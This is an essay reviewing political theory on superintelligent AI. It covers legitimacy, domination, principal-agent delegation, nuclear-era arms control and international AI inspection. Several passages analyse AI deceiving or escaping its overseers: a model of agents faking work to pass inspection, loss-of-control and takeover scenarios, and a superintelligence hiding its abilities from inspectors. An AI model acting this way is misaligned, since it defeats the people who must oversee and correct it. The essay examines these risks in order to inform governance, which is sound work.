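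Shaveko's *The democracy and substantive justice* identifies three of Dahl's arguments against rule by an elite of guardians: ordinary people are as competent about moral truth as any elite, an elite that nobody controls won't act on the moral truth even if it knows it, and only the people themselves can say who belongs to the elite. The first two are about human beings and might be false of a superintelligence, because developers might build one that understood morality better than people do and reliably acted on it. The third still applies, and is more pressing if the staff of one company choose the guardian by training it. Dahl also thought that helping to make the laws you live under is itself a basic freedom, which even perfect guardians would have to take away.

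### Reasons that people can follow

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes a requirement that rules be in some sense justifiable to everyone over whom they claim authority. Rawls's version, in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), allows officials to use political power only if they sincerely believe that their reasons are sufficient and reasonably think that other citizens could accept them. His earlier *Political Liberalism* limits those reasons, on the most basic questions, to common sense and uncontroversial science, which excludes elaborate economic theories that are still in dispute. A superintelligence with a correct but incomprehensible model of the economy would fail this requirement, as a brilliant human economist might.

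Rost distinguishes two ways in which people might be unable to assess an AI's reasons. The Wisconsin risk score was merely *opaque*. It came from a fairly simple statistical program that people couldn't examine because the company claimed it as a trade secret. A superintelligence's reasoning might instead be *incomprehensible*, so that people couldn't follow it even with full access. Rost expects this, because an AI limited to thoughts people can follow would lose the advantage that made it worth consulting.

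That conclusion is too strong, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a computer-assisted proof of the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. By 2014 his team had completed a version that a small program could check line by line. A superintelligence could similarly discover a policy by methods nobody understands, then defend it with an argument that people can follow.

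Citizens have never been able to follow everything in a ruler's mind, either. Appeal courts examine a judge's written opinion because no one can trace her decision through her brain. If public reason requires only a sufficient argument, an AI might provide one. For example, it could propose merging two small hospitals because surgeons who operate more often lose fewer patients, and people could check that claim. But they couldn't check a 40-year forecast of the merger's effects on the region, and they might not know whether the AI had given its real reason. Public reason would therefore allow a superintelligence to make some decisions but not others, so the failure is less complete than Rost finds.

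Rost notes that for the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, legitimate law also has to come from discussion among free and equal citizens, so good reasons from an outsider aren't enough. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes an arrangement that might help, in which the public adopts the rules that bind an AI model, publishes them with reasons, and renews or amends them through public procedures. People could then make the AI's rules without understanding how it thinks, but they would still need some way to tell whether it was obeying them.

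### A master who never interferes

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave is unfree even if his owner is kind and never gives him an order, because the owner could start interfering at any time and nobody could stop him. Pettit calls this *domination*. In his theory, a state can use force without dominating its citizens, but only if they share equally in controlling it. By this standard, a superintelligence that nobody could control would dominate everyone, even if it ruled benevolently.

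Rost thinks this case requires new theory, because it is unclear what contesting a decision would mean when the other side is far more capable. But Pettit's theory already clearly implies that nobody should have such a master. It is less helpful about the remedy. Republicans in Pettit's tradition usually recommend stricter oversight, narrower powers or new officials, none of which reduces a gap in ability. The remaining options are to avoid building such a system or to keep it out of government.

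Several superintelligences might check one another. Rost considers only a single AI but accepts that rivals could help with resilience and non-domination. Rivals could also improve citizens' understanding, just as two expert witnesses who look for mistakes in each other's testimony can teach a lot to jurors who know no chemistry. This would work best if different developers had built the systems by different methods, since copies of one model would probably share its errors and might cooperate.

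Rival AI systems could still dominate people if the systems were accountable only to each other. In 1215 English barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta, which limited what he could do to a free man. A large share of the peasants were not legally free, so its best-known protections didn't cover them. People would need some power of their own over the AI systems, such as deciding which one got more computing power after a dispute.

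### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's theory is the most favourable to AI. *The Problem of Authority* asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. Raz answers that authority is a service, justified when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by following their own judgement. For example, you already have a reason not to poison yourself, and you'll act on it more reliably by following the dose on a medicine label than by working out a safe dose yourself, even if you don't understand how the regulator chose it.

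Raz adds that an authority is legitimate only on matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for yourself. Some matters, such as choosing a husband, don't meet this condition. People also have to be able to find out whether an authority meets the conditions.

Under his theory, a government can have authority over some people and some matters but not others. An expert pharmacologist, for example, may not have to obey the government on drug safety, because she knows more about it than officials do. No one would know more than a superintelligent AI about anything, so exceptions like hers would disappear. The AI's authority could then become very broad without anyone having decided that it should govern.

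Rost regards Raz's theory as the most promising route to legitimate AI government, as long as people can still compare the AI's record with what would have happened otherwise. A hospital can do this for drug doses by running a trial, but it is much harder for an AI that runs the world economy, because there is no second world economy to compare it with. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* also argues that Raz's main condition doesn't capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. For example, a citizen who could design a better tax system than parliament's still seems to owe the tax that parliament voted for.

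Raz's and Estlund's theories still apply fairly well to superintelligent AI, and they complement each other. Raz's theory explains why people might be right to obey an AI on matters where they can check its results, while Estlund's explains why success on those matters doesn't give it a general right to rule.

### Is the result built into the tests?

Rost took the six tests from theories that value understanding and control by citizens, then applied them to a system that is by definition beyond human understanding. A critic could say this made the result certain from the start. Rost answers that the tests gave mixed results for human institutions. Central banks largely pass the accountability test, for example, while emergency powers do badly on corrigibility.

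This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could pass them. For legitimacy and non-domination, the result does follow almost directly from the definitions. It still has value, because a proof's conclusion is also contained in its premises, and few people had noticed this one. But it means that someone who cares only about good outcomes has no reason to accept Rost's conclusion. Rost's best reply is that even this person needs an independent way to find out whether the outcomes are good.

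The other four tests depend more on facts. People could experiment with weaker systems first to learn whether they could keep an off-switch working or stop an AI's powers from growing.

### Does a cleverer agent escape its principal?

Accountability is a special case of the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent it can watch only imperfectly. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers the economic theory of this problem and the law of agency "robust" frameworks for many of the challenges that AI agents raise. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply the theory to AI systems that supervise other AI systems. It is less clear that the theory still works when the agent is far more intelligent than the principal.

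The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as profits or fewer complaints to the police, and gradually gain influence until people can no longer change course. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson objected that this conflicts with a large body of research on delegation. Economists have found that delegation gets harder when agents can hide more, when results are noisier and when agents can coordinate, but not that it gets harder when agents are smarter, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest losses. Hanson doubts that a 12-year-old queen would be worse off, on average, for choosing a more capable minister.

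Stuart Armstrong replied with examples of real child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*. Richard III was supposed to protect the 12-year-old Edward V of England but deposed him. A ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists study agents who are subject to courts and police, and that agents who can get away with it betray their principals completely. He adds that advisers have deposed many adult rulers too. A commenter replied that the examples therefore don't show that a gap in ability matters unless child rulers were deposed more often than adult ones. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but it doesn't affect Armstrong's point about courts.

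A simple model shows what cleverness does while the courts still work. An agent can do a job properly at a cost of *e* or fake it for nothing. Proper work passes inspection with probability *h* and faked work with probability *f*, and the principal pays a bonus *b* for work that passes. The agent works properly only if *hb* − *e* is at least *fb*, so the bonus has to be at least

*e*/(*h* − *f*).

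With *e* = 10, *h* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.4, the bonus is 25. The agent expects to receive 20 for work that costs it 10, and economists call the extra 10 an *agency rent*. If a cleverer agent can do the work at a cost of 2, the bonus falls to 5 and the rent to 2, which supports Hanson. But if the agent instead gets better at faking, so that *f* rises to 0.7 while *e* stays at 10, the bonus becomes 100 and the rent 70. Once faked work passes as often as real work, no bonus can make the agent work honestly. The effect of intelligence therefore depends on whether the agent improves faster at the job or at fooling the inspector.

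In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined the research that Hanson relied on. They searched extensively, including by asking specialists, and found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They also found that the models' results depend heavily on their exact assumptions, and that most models assume somebody can enforce the contract. Christiano told them that he didn't expect unusually large rents. He was worried that AI systems would save ordinary rents and eventually have more influence than people.

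Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Carlier and Davidson discussed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic. It succeeds with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. A model in which the principal has already thought of this can't show how likely such surprises are. Carlier and Davidson thought people would learn little from adding surprises to the models, because the result would follow directly from the assumption. Hanson replied that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still useful. He also thought that their general complaint that conclusions depend on assumptions would apply equally to any theory.

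Hanson is right that intelligence alone doesn't ruin delegation, and the model above can represent a fairly clever agent. But none of this research shows that a principal can control an agent that no court can punish, and a governing superintelligence would be such an agent. Carlier and Davidson add that people would stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce contracts with them. That is plausible for a shopping assistant, but much less so for a system that a country depends on.

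### Rulers above human beings

Political theorists disagree about much of sovereignty, but they take for granted that the sovereign is human. Wendt and Duvall (2008), in *Sovereignty and the UFO*, regard this as a historical achievement. For thousands of years people believed that gods and nature shared in ruling them. Modern states recognise no such rivals, and Wendt and Duvall think this is one reason these states can command so much loyalty. If God visibly appeared on Earth, people might not go on obeying their governments.

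Wendt and Duvall argue that governments have never seriously investigated unidentified flying objects because the possibility of alien visitors threatens the belief that only humans can rule. Animals may have minds, but they don't threaten human rule because people are more intelligent. Visitors from another planet might be far more intelligent than people, and could then rule in their own right. Their arrival could also bring conquest or create pressure for a world government.

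Henry Farrell, who later co-wrote *AI as Social Technology*, criticised this explanation on the blog Good Authority. He argued that states ignore plenty of strange claims, and that the US government had funded a search for signals from distant civilisations. Duvall and Wendt (2008) replied in *But you won't find it that way* that distant aliens don't threaten anyone's rule, but conceded that their theory was unproven.

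One objection to extending the theory to AI is that the American and Chinese governments have set up a dialogue about superintelligence, so they can evidently discuss something that might outthink them. Wendt and Duvall could reply that officials still discuss it as a weapon or a product that one country will own, and rarely as a possible ruler. Their point about sovereignty also doesn't depend on UFOs. If laws and treaties assume that every ruler is a person or a group of people, they don't settle whether an AI's commands could be law.

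Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* applies Aristotle's classification of governments, which sorts them by how many people rule and whether they rule for everyone's benefit or their own. Inoue classifies a singleton as a monarchy if it is aligned and a tyranny if it isn't. A multipolar world would probably be an oligarchy, with a small chance that the competing powers would cooperate for the common good, as in an aristocracy. Inoue prefers an "ecosystem" in which many AI systems, people and companies depend on one another. This would be rule by the many, which Aristotle called a *polity* in its good form. The bad form would be mob rule.

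The classification assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is whether an AI would rule for everyone's benefit. Aristotle's categories only name the possible answers. Inoue expects the ecosystem to be stable because all its members would suffer if it collapsed, but that would protect people only if the AI systems continued to need them.

Another passage in Aristotle's *Politics* is more useful, and it qualifies Rost's claim that cognitive comparability has gone unexamined. Aristotle imagines someone whose virtue and political ability are so great that nobody else's compare. Such a person would be like a god among men, and it would make no sense to bind him by laws meant for equals. Aristotle cites a fable in which the hares demand equality and the lions ask where the hares' claws and teeth are. Greek cities sometimes exiled people who had become too powerful, but Aristotle concludes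 that everyone should willingly obey a person of such outstanding virtue as king for life.

Aristotle's conclusion depends on the ruler being more virtuous than everyone else, not just cleverer. If people had overwhelming evidence of a superintelligence's ability but knew very little about its virtue, his argument would give them no reason to obey it. They might also be unable to exile it. Exile worked in Athens because a man who lost the vote had to leave the city.

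## What does AI strategy gain and lose by keeping to conventional political frameworks?

Governments are already making AI policy, so they can't wait for theorists to settle which parts of political science would still apply to superintelligence. Officials can make bad policy by starting from the treaties, regulators and elections they know and adapting them to AI, but also by assuming that superintelligence would change so much that relying on them would only mislead.

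### Power as a blind spot

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that people who worry about AI causing human extinction were overlooking questions about power. They had thought hard about how one AI system could serve one person or group, but much less about what happens when many people with different interests control many AI systems.

Critch thought this was partly deliberate. Early writers on AI risk feared that if they discussed whose values a superintelligence would serve, governments and companies would start fighting over it. As a graduate student, Critch had also come to resent the question of who would control AI, because he found that people used it to avoid the subject of extinction. A popular essay by Yudkowsky warned that people reason badly about politics, and Critch suspected that many readers avoided politics as a result, though the essay didn't tell them to. By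 2021 states and companies were competing over AI anyway, so staying silent no longer helped.

Paul Christiano disagreed. He estimated that less than 2% of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference in 2020 dealt with interactions between several AI systems, compared with 10–20% of the work by people concerned about AI risk. He also wanted to separate two subjects that Critch had combined: how parties with different interests can reach a deal, and how to shift the balance of power towards a particular side. Christiano preferred to work on problems where everyone could gain, and he worried that research on alignment would turn into arguments about who should be in charge.

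Critch replied that the average AI researcher was the wrong comparison, because the future will depend largely on people who are very good at gaining power. He is right that strategists need to understand such people. Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that makes AI safer but costs 20% more. An engineer might consider the problem solved, but a political scientist would ask why a company would pay extra if its competitors didn't. Christiano's distinction is still useful, because someone can study that question without trying to help one company win.

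### Institutions that already work

Political science also offers tools that officials can use immediately. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for how their warships should behave near each other, to prevent accidents from starting a war. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft, which officials could support whatever they think about superintelligence.

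*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies the six tests of legitimate authority to arrangements that already govern AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does very well on accountability. It reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, collects reports of harm afterwards and can order a recall. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. This oversight works because most of these devices do one narrow job that reviewers can check.

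Rost finds that requiring companies to disclose more, the usual remedy for secrecy, becomes less useful as AI gets more capable. Disclosure would largely solve the problem with Wisconsin's secret risk score, but it does much less for a system that detects when it is being tested and behaves differently. The evidence is limited. Rost did all the ratings alone, and because some of the most capable systems also have the weakest rules, the six cases can't show whether capability or poor rules caused the problems.

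### Using political science to design AI

The Stanford political economist Andrew Hall wants his field to help build AI as well as regulate it. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, he uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens and officials understand and influence politics, rather than a system smarter than all of them.

The first is information. Research on American newspapers found that heavier coverage taught voters more about their candidates and made legislators work harder. AI could inform voters much more thoroughly, but it can also mislead them. Hall's team found that AI models advised left-wing voters in Japan to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models could access much of the party's website but very little from established newspapers.

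The second part is representation. Each citizen could have an AI delegate that follows council meetings, claims benefits she has overlooked and suggests how to vote. This is a principal-agent problem, which is familiar to political scientists. In Hall's experiments, agents that did repetitive work became more likely to complain in Marxist terms, and small changes in the wording of shareholder proposals reversed agents' voting advice. The company that runs the model can also change the delegate at any time, so a citizen might not be able to trust it with a complaint against that company. Hall suggests giving delegates something like a trustee's duty to a client, with technical safeguards that would reveal a breach.

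The third part is governing the AI companies. Some publish "constitutions" for their models, but the company that writes one also interprets it, enforces it and can rewrite it at any time. Hall proposes that a company could promise to accept outside reviewers with the power to halt its work, provided its competitors did the same. Having AI agents design the governance probably wouldn't help. When Hall asked a group of them to govern themselves, they expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and achieved almost nothing else.

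Hall's programme is practical because researchers can test much of it on school boards and shareholder votes, where mistakes do little harm. But it assumes that people can still notice a bad tool and replace it, which may not be true of a superintelligence. His claim that everyone knows an international pause in AI development will never happen is too confident, given what governments seriously considered after the invention of the atomic bomb. Hall discloses that he advises Meta, which would have to follow rules of the kind he proposes, and says his writing is independent of this work.

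### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the offer came about and why it failed.

A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspections alone could not prevent an arms race. It proposed an international authority that would own all the world's bomb-making material and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The plants would be spread across several countries, so that no country would have them all if the agreement collapsed.

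President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch made it harsher. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which no government could veto. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its nuclear resources at the start, while the United States could keep making bombs for most of the process. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order, requiring all existing bombs to be destroyed within three months. In the final vote that December, ten countries supported Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

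The US commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, had seen the problem. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, which were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Suppose revealing this information would cost the Soviet Union 10, and American disarmament would later be worth 30 to it. If *q* is the chance that the United States keeps its promise, the Soviet Union should accept only when

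30*q* > 10,

which means when *q* is above one third. If the two sides could divide the deal into ten exchanges, each costing the Soviet Union 1 and bringing it 3, it would risk only 1 before finding out whether the Americans were sincere. But it is hard to reveal a secret network of factories in ten equal parts, because inspectors who find one factory may learn where the others are.

Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think this and several other obstacles would probably have defeated even a well-designed plan. Stalin was determined to have his own bomb, and many American officials expected to stay ahead for years. In 1948, a year before the Soviets tested a bomb, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote that they used "axle grease where we use fine lubricating oils".

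According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, the UN dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that followed in 1957 was much weaker.

Guerreschi, who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, wants to persuade Trump to lead a US–China treaty based on the original plan. History gives him some support, since a government with a monopoly on a decisive weapon did officially propose to surrender it. But he probably should not copy Baruch's terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports one researcher's conclusion that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Chinese leaders would probably see an AI treaty the same way if it required them to stop first.

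### What an AI agency could borrow

The IAEA is the usual model for an international AI agency. OpenAI's leaders suggested something similar in 2023, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposal for the United States and China to help set up such an agency by 2028. Governments have shown less interest. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that the UN's Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in 2024, didn't mention one.

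*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the IAEA's inspectors look for secret nuclear work and report to a board of 35 countries. The agency can't punish anyone itself, but if the board thinks a country has broken its agreements, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

Inspection would be useful for AI because training an advanced system takes a scarce input. Bomb-makers need enriched uranium or plutonium, and AI developers need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Suppose a treaty requires a licence for any training run of more than 10²⁵ calculations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. With *n* chips, a run of that size takes

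10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × *n*)

seconds. That is 29 days with 10,000 chips and 289 days with 1,000. A government that wanted to cheat would have to hide either a very large data centre for a month or a smaller one for most of a year, and inspectors who knew where the chips had gone would have a fair chance of finding it.

Governments could begin checking compliance before all the technology is ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that many ideal tools for this don't exist yet, but that physical access to data centres can often replace them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends trial inspections, and notes that Soviet objections to inspectors obstructed arms control for years. The agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. Giving every chip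 a unique identity would make both inspections and intelligence more useful.

A right to inspect isn't enough if nobody uses it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand an inspection of a suspect site, but none ever has. The treaty on biological weapons has no formal verification system, and countries have broken it.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

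The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. But AI developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. If the computing needed fell by two-thirds each year, the 1,000 hidden chips could do in 96 days what had taken 289 the year before, and in 32 days a year after that. The agency would have to keep lowering its limit, and each reduction would affect more ordinary businesses.

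**Software can be copied.** Inspectors can discover a theft of plutonium by weighing what remains, but that kind of check doesn't work for a trained AI model, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. Hatz notes that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on chips, since running a model usually takes far fewer chips than training it.

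**AI has enormous civilian value.** In the 1940s only a few places had nuclear facilities, and nobody knew what they would be worth commercially. Companies already use AI throughout the economy, so limiting it would cost far more than limiting nuclear technology would have then. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that its proposed treaty would give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It still favours the treaty, on the grounds that a race to superintelligence would be even more dangerous.

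Rost points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but that there is no equivalent measure of what an AI can do. Unlike plutonium, a superintelligence might also respond to an inspection by hiding its abilities or talking the inspector out of his suspicions.

An agency would therefore be more useful for limiting who can build a superintelligence than for controlling one that already exists. Even at that, it would have trouble with the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because both can veto Security Council action. Abolishing the veto might not help much. Baruch's critics pointed out that the only real penalty for a great power was war, which other countries could threaten with or without the veto.

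Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It gives analysts precise concepts, shows them what is likely to fail and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't justify copying nuclear institutions, because an AI agency could have a board and hundreds of inspectors and still be unable to recognise a dangerous system.

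### Winning the race and losing control

Frameworks built around competing states encourage officials to ask which country will win. Some American policymakers called the atomic bomb "the winning weapon", and most of them looked no more than about a decade ahead. Thinking this way could be worse with AI, because the winning country might not control the AI it has built.

Suppose a government that develops AI carefully has a 50% chance of finishing first, and whoever finishes first has a 90% chance of keeping control of the AI. If the government rushes, its chance of finishing first rises to 70%, but the winner's chance of keeping control falls to 60%, whoever the winner is. An official who considers only the chance of finishing first will recommend rushing. But rushing lowers the chance that her country both finishes first and keeps control from 45% (0.5 × 0.9) to 42% (0.7 × 0.6). The case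 for rushing is even weaker if she thinks a rival's controlled AI would be better than an uncontrolled one.

This mistake is fairly easy to correct within political science, since she only has to include loss of control among the possible outcomes in her calculation.

Slow institutions are a harder problem. Governments founded the IAEA 12 years after Hiroshima and took another 11 years to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which strengthened the agency. Meanwhile, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the number of American and Soviet warheads rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. The world survived that delay, but it might not be so lucky with a technology that could escape its owner's control during a similar one.

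### Shifting existing views

Bostrom and colleagues offer a way to use existing political views without assuming that those views already fit superintelligence. They call it a *vector field* approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. Each point is a political view that someone holds now, and its arrow shows how that view should change to account for superintelligence.

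Let *X* be the importance that someone gives to a goal today, and *Y* the special circumstances that superintelligence would create. The method looks for a function *f* that gives the goal's new importance,

*f*(*X*, *Y*).

A socialist and a libertarian can start with very different values of *X* and still have reason to move in the same direction.

A parliament deciding whether to license a company to build a superintelligence, and on what terms, would face the question of how to share the wealth. In 2017 the world economy produced about $81 trillion. Giving all 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year would have cost $304 trillion, so even the most generous legislator couldn't have supported it. If superintelligence made the economy 75 times larger, the same payments would take only 5% of output. A libertarian who would never give away more than 5% could then vote for them alongside a socialist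 who would give 40%.

Bostrom and colleagues call this small but reliable generosity *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. Whether a donor gives 1% or 10% matters a great deal today, but in a world that rich, it would matter most that the people in control gave something.

The other main recommendations, which they call *desiderata*, would affect the licence too:

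- **Efficiency.** Legislators should care more than usual about getting the benefits soon, but also about safety, because a mistake could be impossible to repair. They should avoid sudden disruption and have drastic measures available in case international cooperation fails.
- **Allocation.** Everyone exposed to the danger should share in the gains, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. The licence should also limit sudden changes in who holds wealth and power.
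- **Population.** The company should avoid creating digital minds that suffer, which it might do by accident while training a system. Parliament would also need rules about copying such minds. A state can promise to support every child whose parents can't, but not if a parent can make a million children in an afternoon.
- **Process.** Parliament would need unusual wisdom and technical knowledge, the ability to act quickly, and a willingness to reconsider old principles. For example, public participation brings in information and gives different interests a voice. If an AI could do both better, defenders of participation would have to rely more on its value in itself.

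The method gives a direction for adjusting a political view but not a distance, and its recommendations can conflict. For example, acting quickly is easier if a few people hold a lot of power, which goes against the advice on allocation. The method also works only if superintelligence affects different political views in similar ways. If every view needed its own adjustment, the method would be just a long list of adjustments.

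A less obvious limit is that Bostrom and colleagues leave out any change that would be bad for everyone if everyone made it. For example, superintelligence might give two countries stronger reasons to attack each other, but the recommendations don't include more attacks. That is sensible in advice about good policy, but a parliament would still need theories of deterrence and bargaining to predict what the countries would do. The method also assumes that superintelligence is coming and leaves the design of specific policies to later work.

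### Acting without permission

People who discard politics can make the opposite mistake. On the engineering argument, all that matters is whether the first superintelligence is aligned, so asking who authorised its builders can seem pointless. A small group that trusted its own judgement might then decide to take control of the world to save it.

One recommendation from Bostrom and colleagues comes close to this danger. They want somebody to be able to prevent a catastrophe that a failure of cooperation would otherwise cause, perhaps by setting up a singleton or a system of intensive surveillance. They make this conditional on a real emergency, but a company that would end up running the world is badly placed to judge whether the emergency is real.

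The danger grows with the number of groups that could act alone. Suppose there is no emergency, and ten developers each have a 5% chance of mistakenly believing that there is one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

If six of the ten had to agree first, the chance would fall to about three in a million. However, the same rule would sometimes prevent necessary action. If the emergency were real and each developer had a 60% chance of recognising it, at least one would almost certainly do so, but six or more would agree only about 63% of the time.

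Experts can also be wrong about their own field. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan relied on "denatured" nuclear fuel, which was supposed to work in power stations but not in bombs, and the proposed authority would have supplied it to countries around the world. Zaidi and Dafoe note that such fuel wasn't technically possible, although people believed it was at the time. A group that acts in secret has fewer critics who might find such a mistake.

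Relying on slow institutions does the most harm if superintelligence arrives soon. Giving a few people emergency powers is dangerous even if it never arrives, because they could use those powers against everyone else. A parliament can reduce the danger of emergency powers by deciding in advance who may declare an emergency, what evidence they need and when their powers expire. It can reduce the danger of relying on slow institutions by slowing AI development until ordinary procedures can keep up, which Bostrom and colleagues accept as an alternative to faster government. Slowing down would work only if other countries did the same, so the parliament would still need inspectors to check compliance by counting AI chips.
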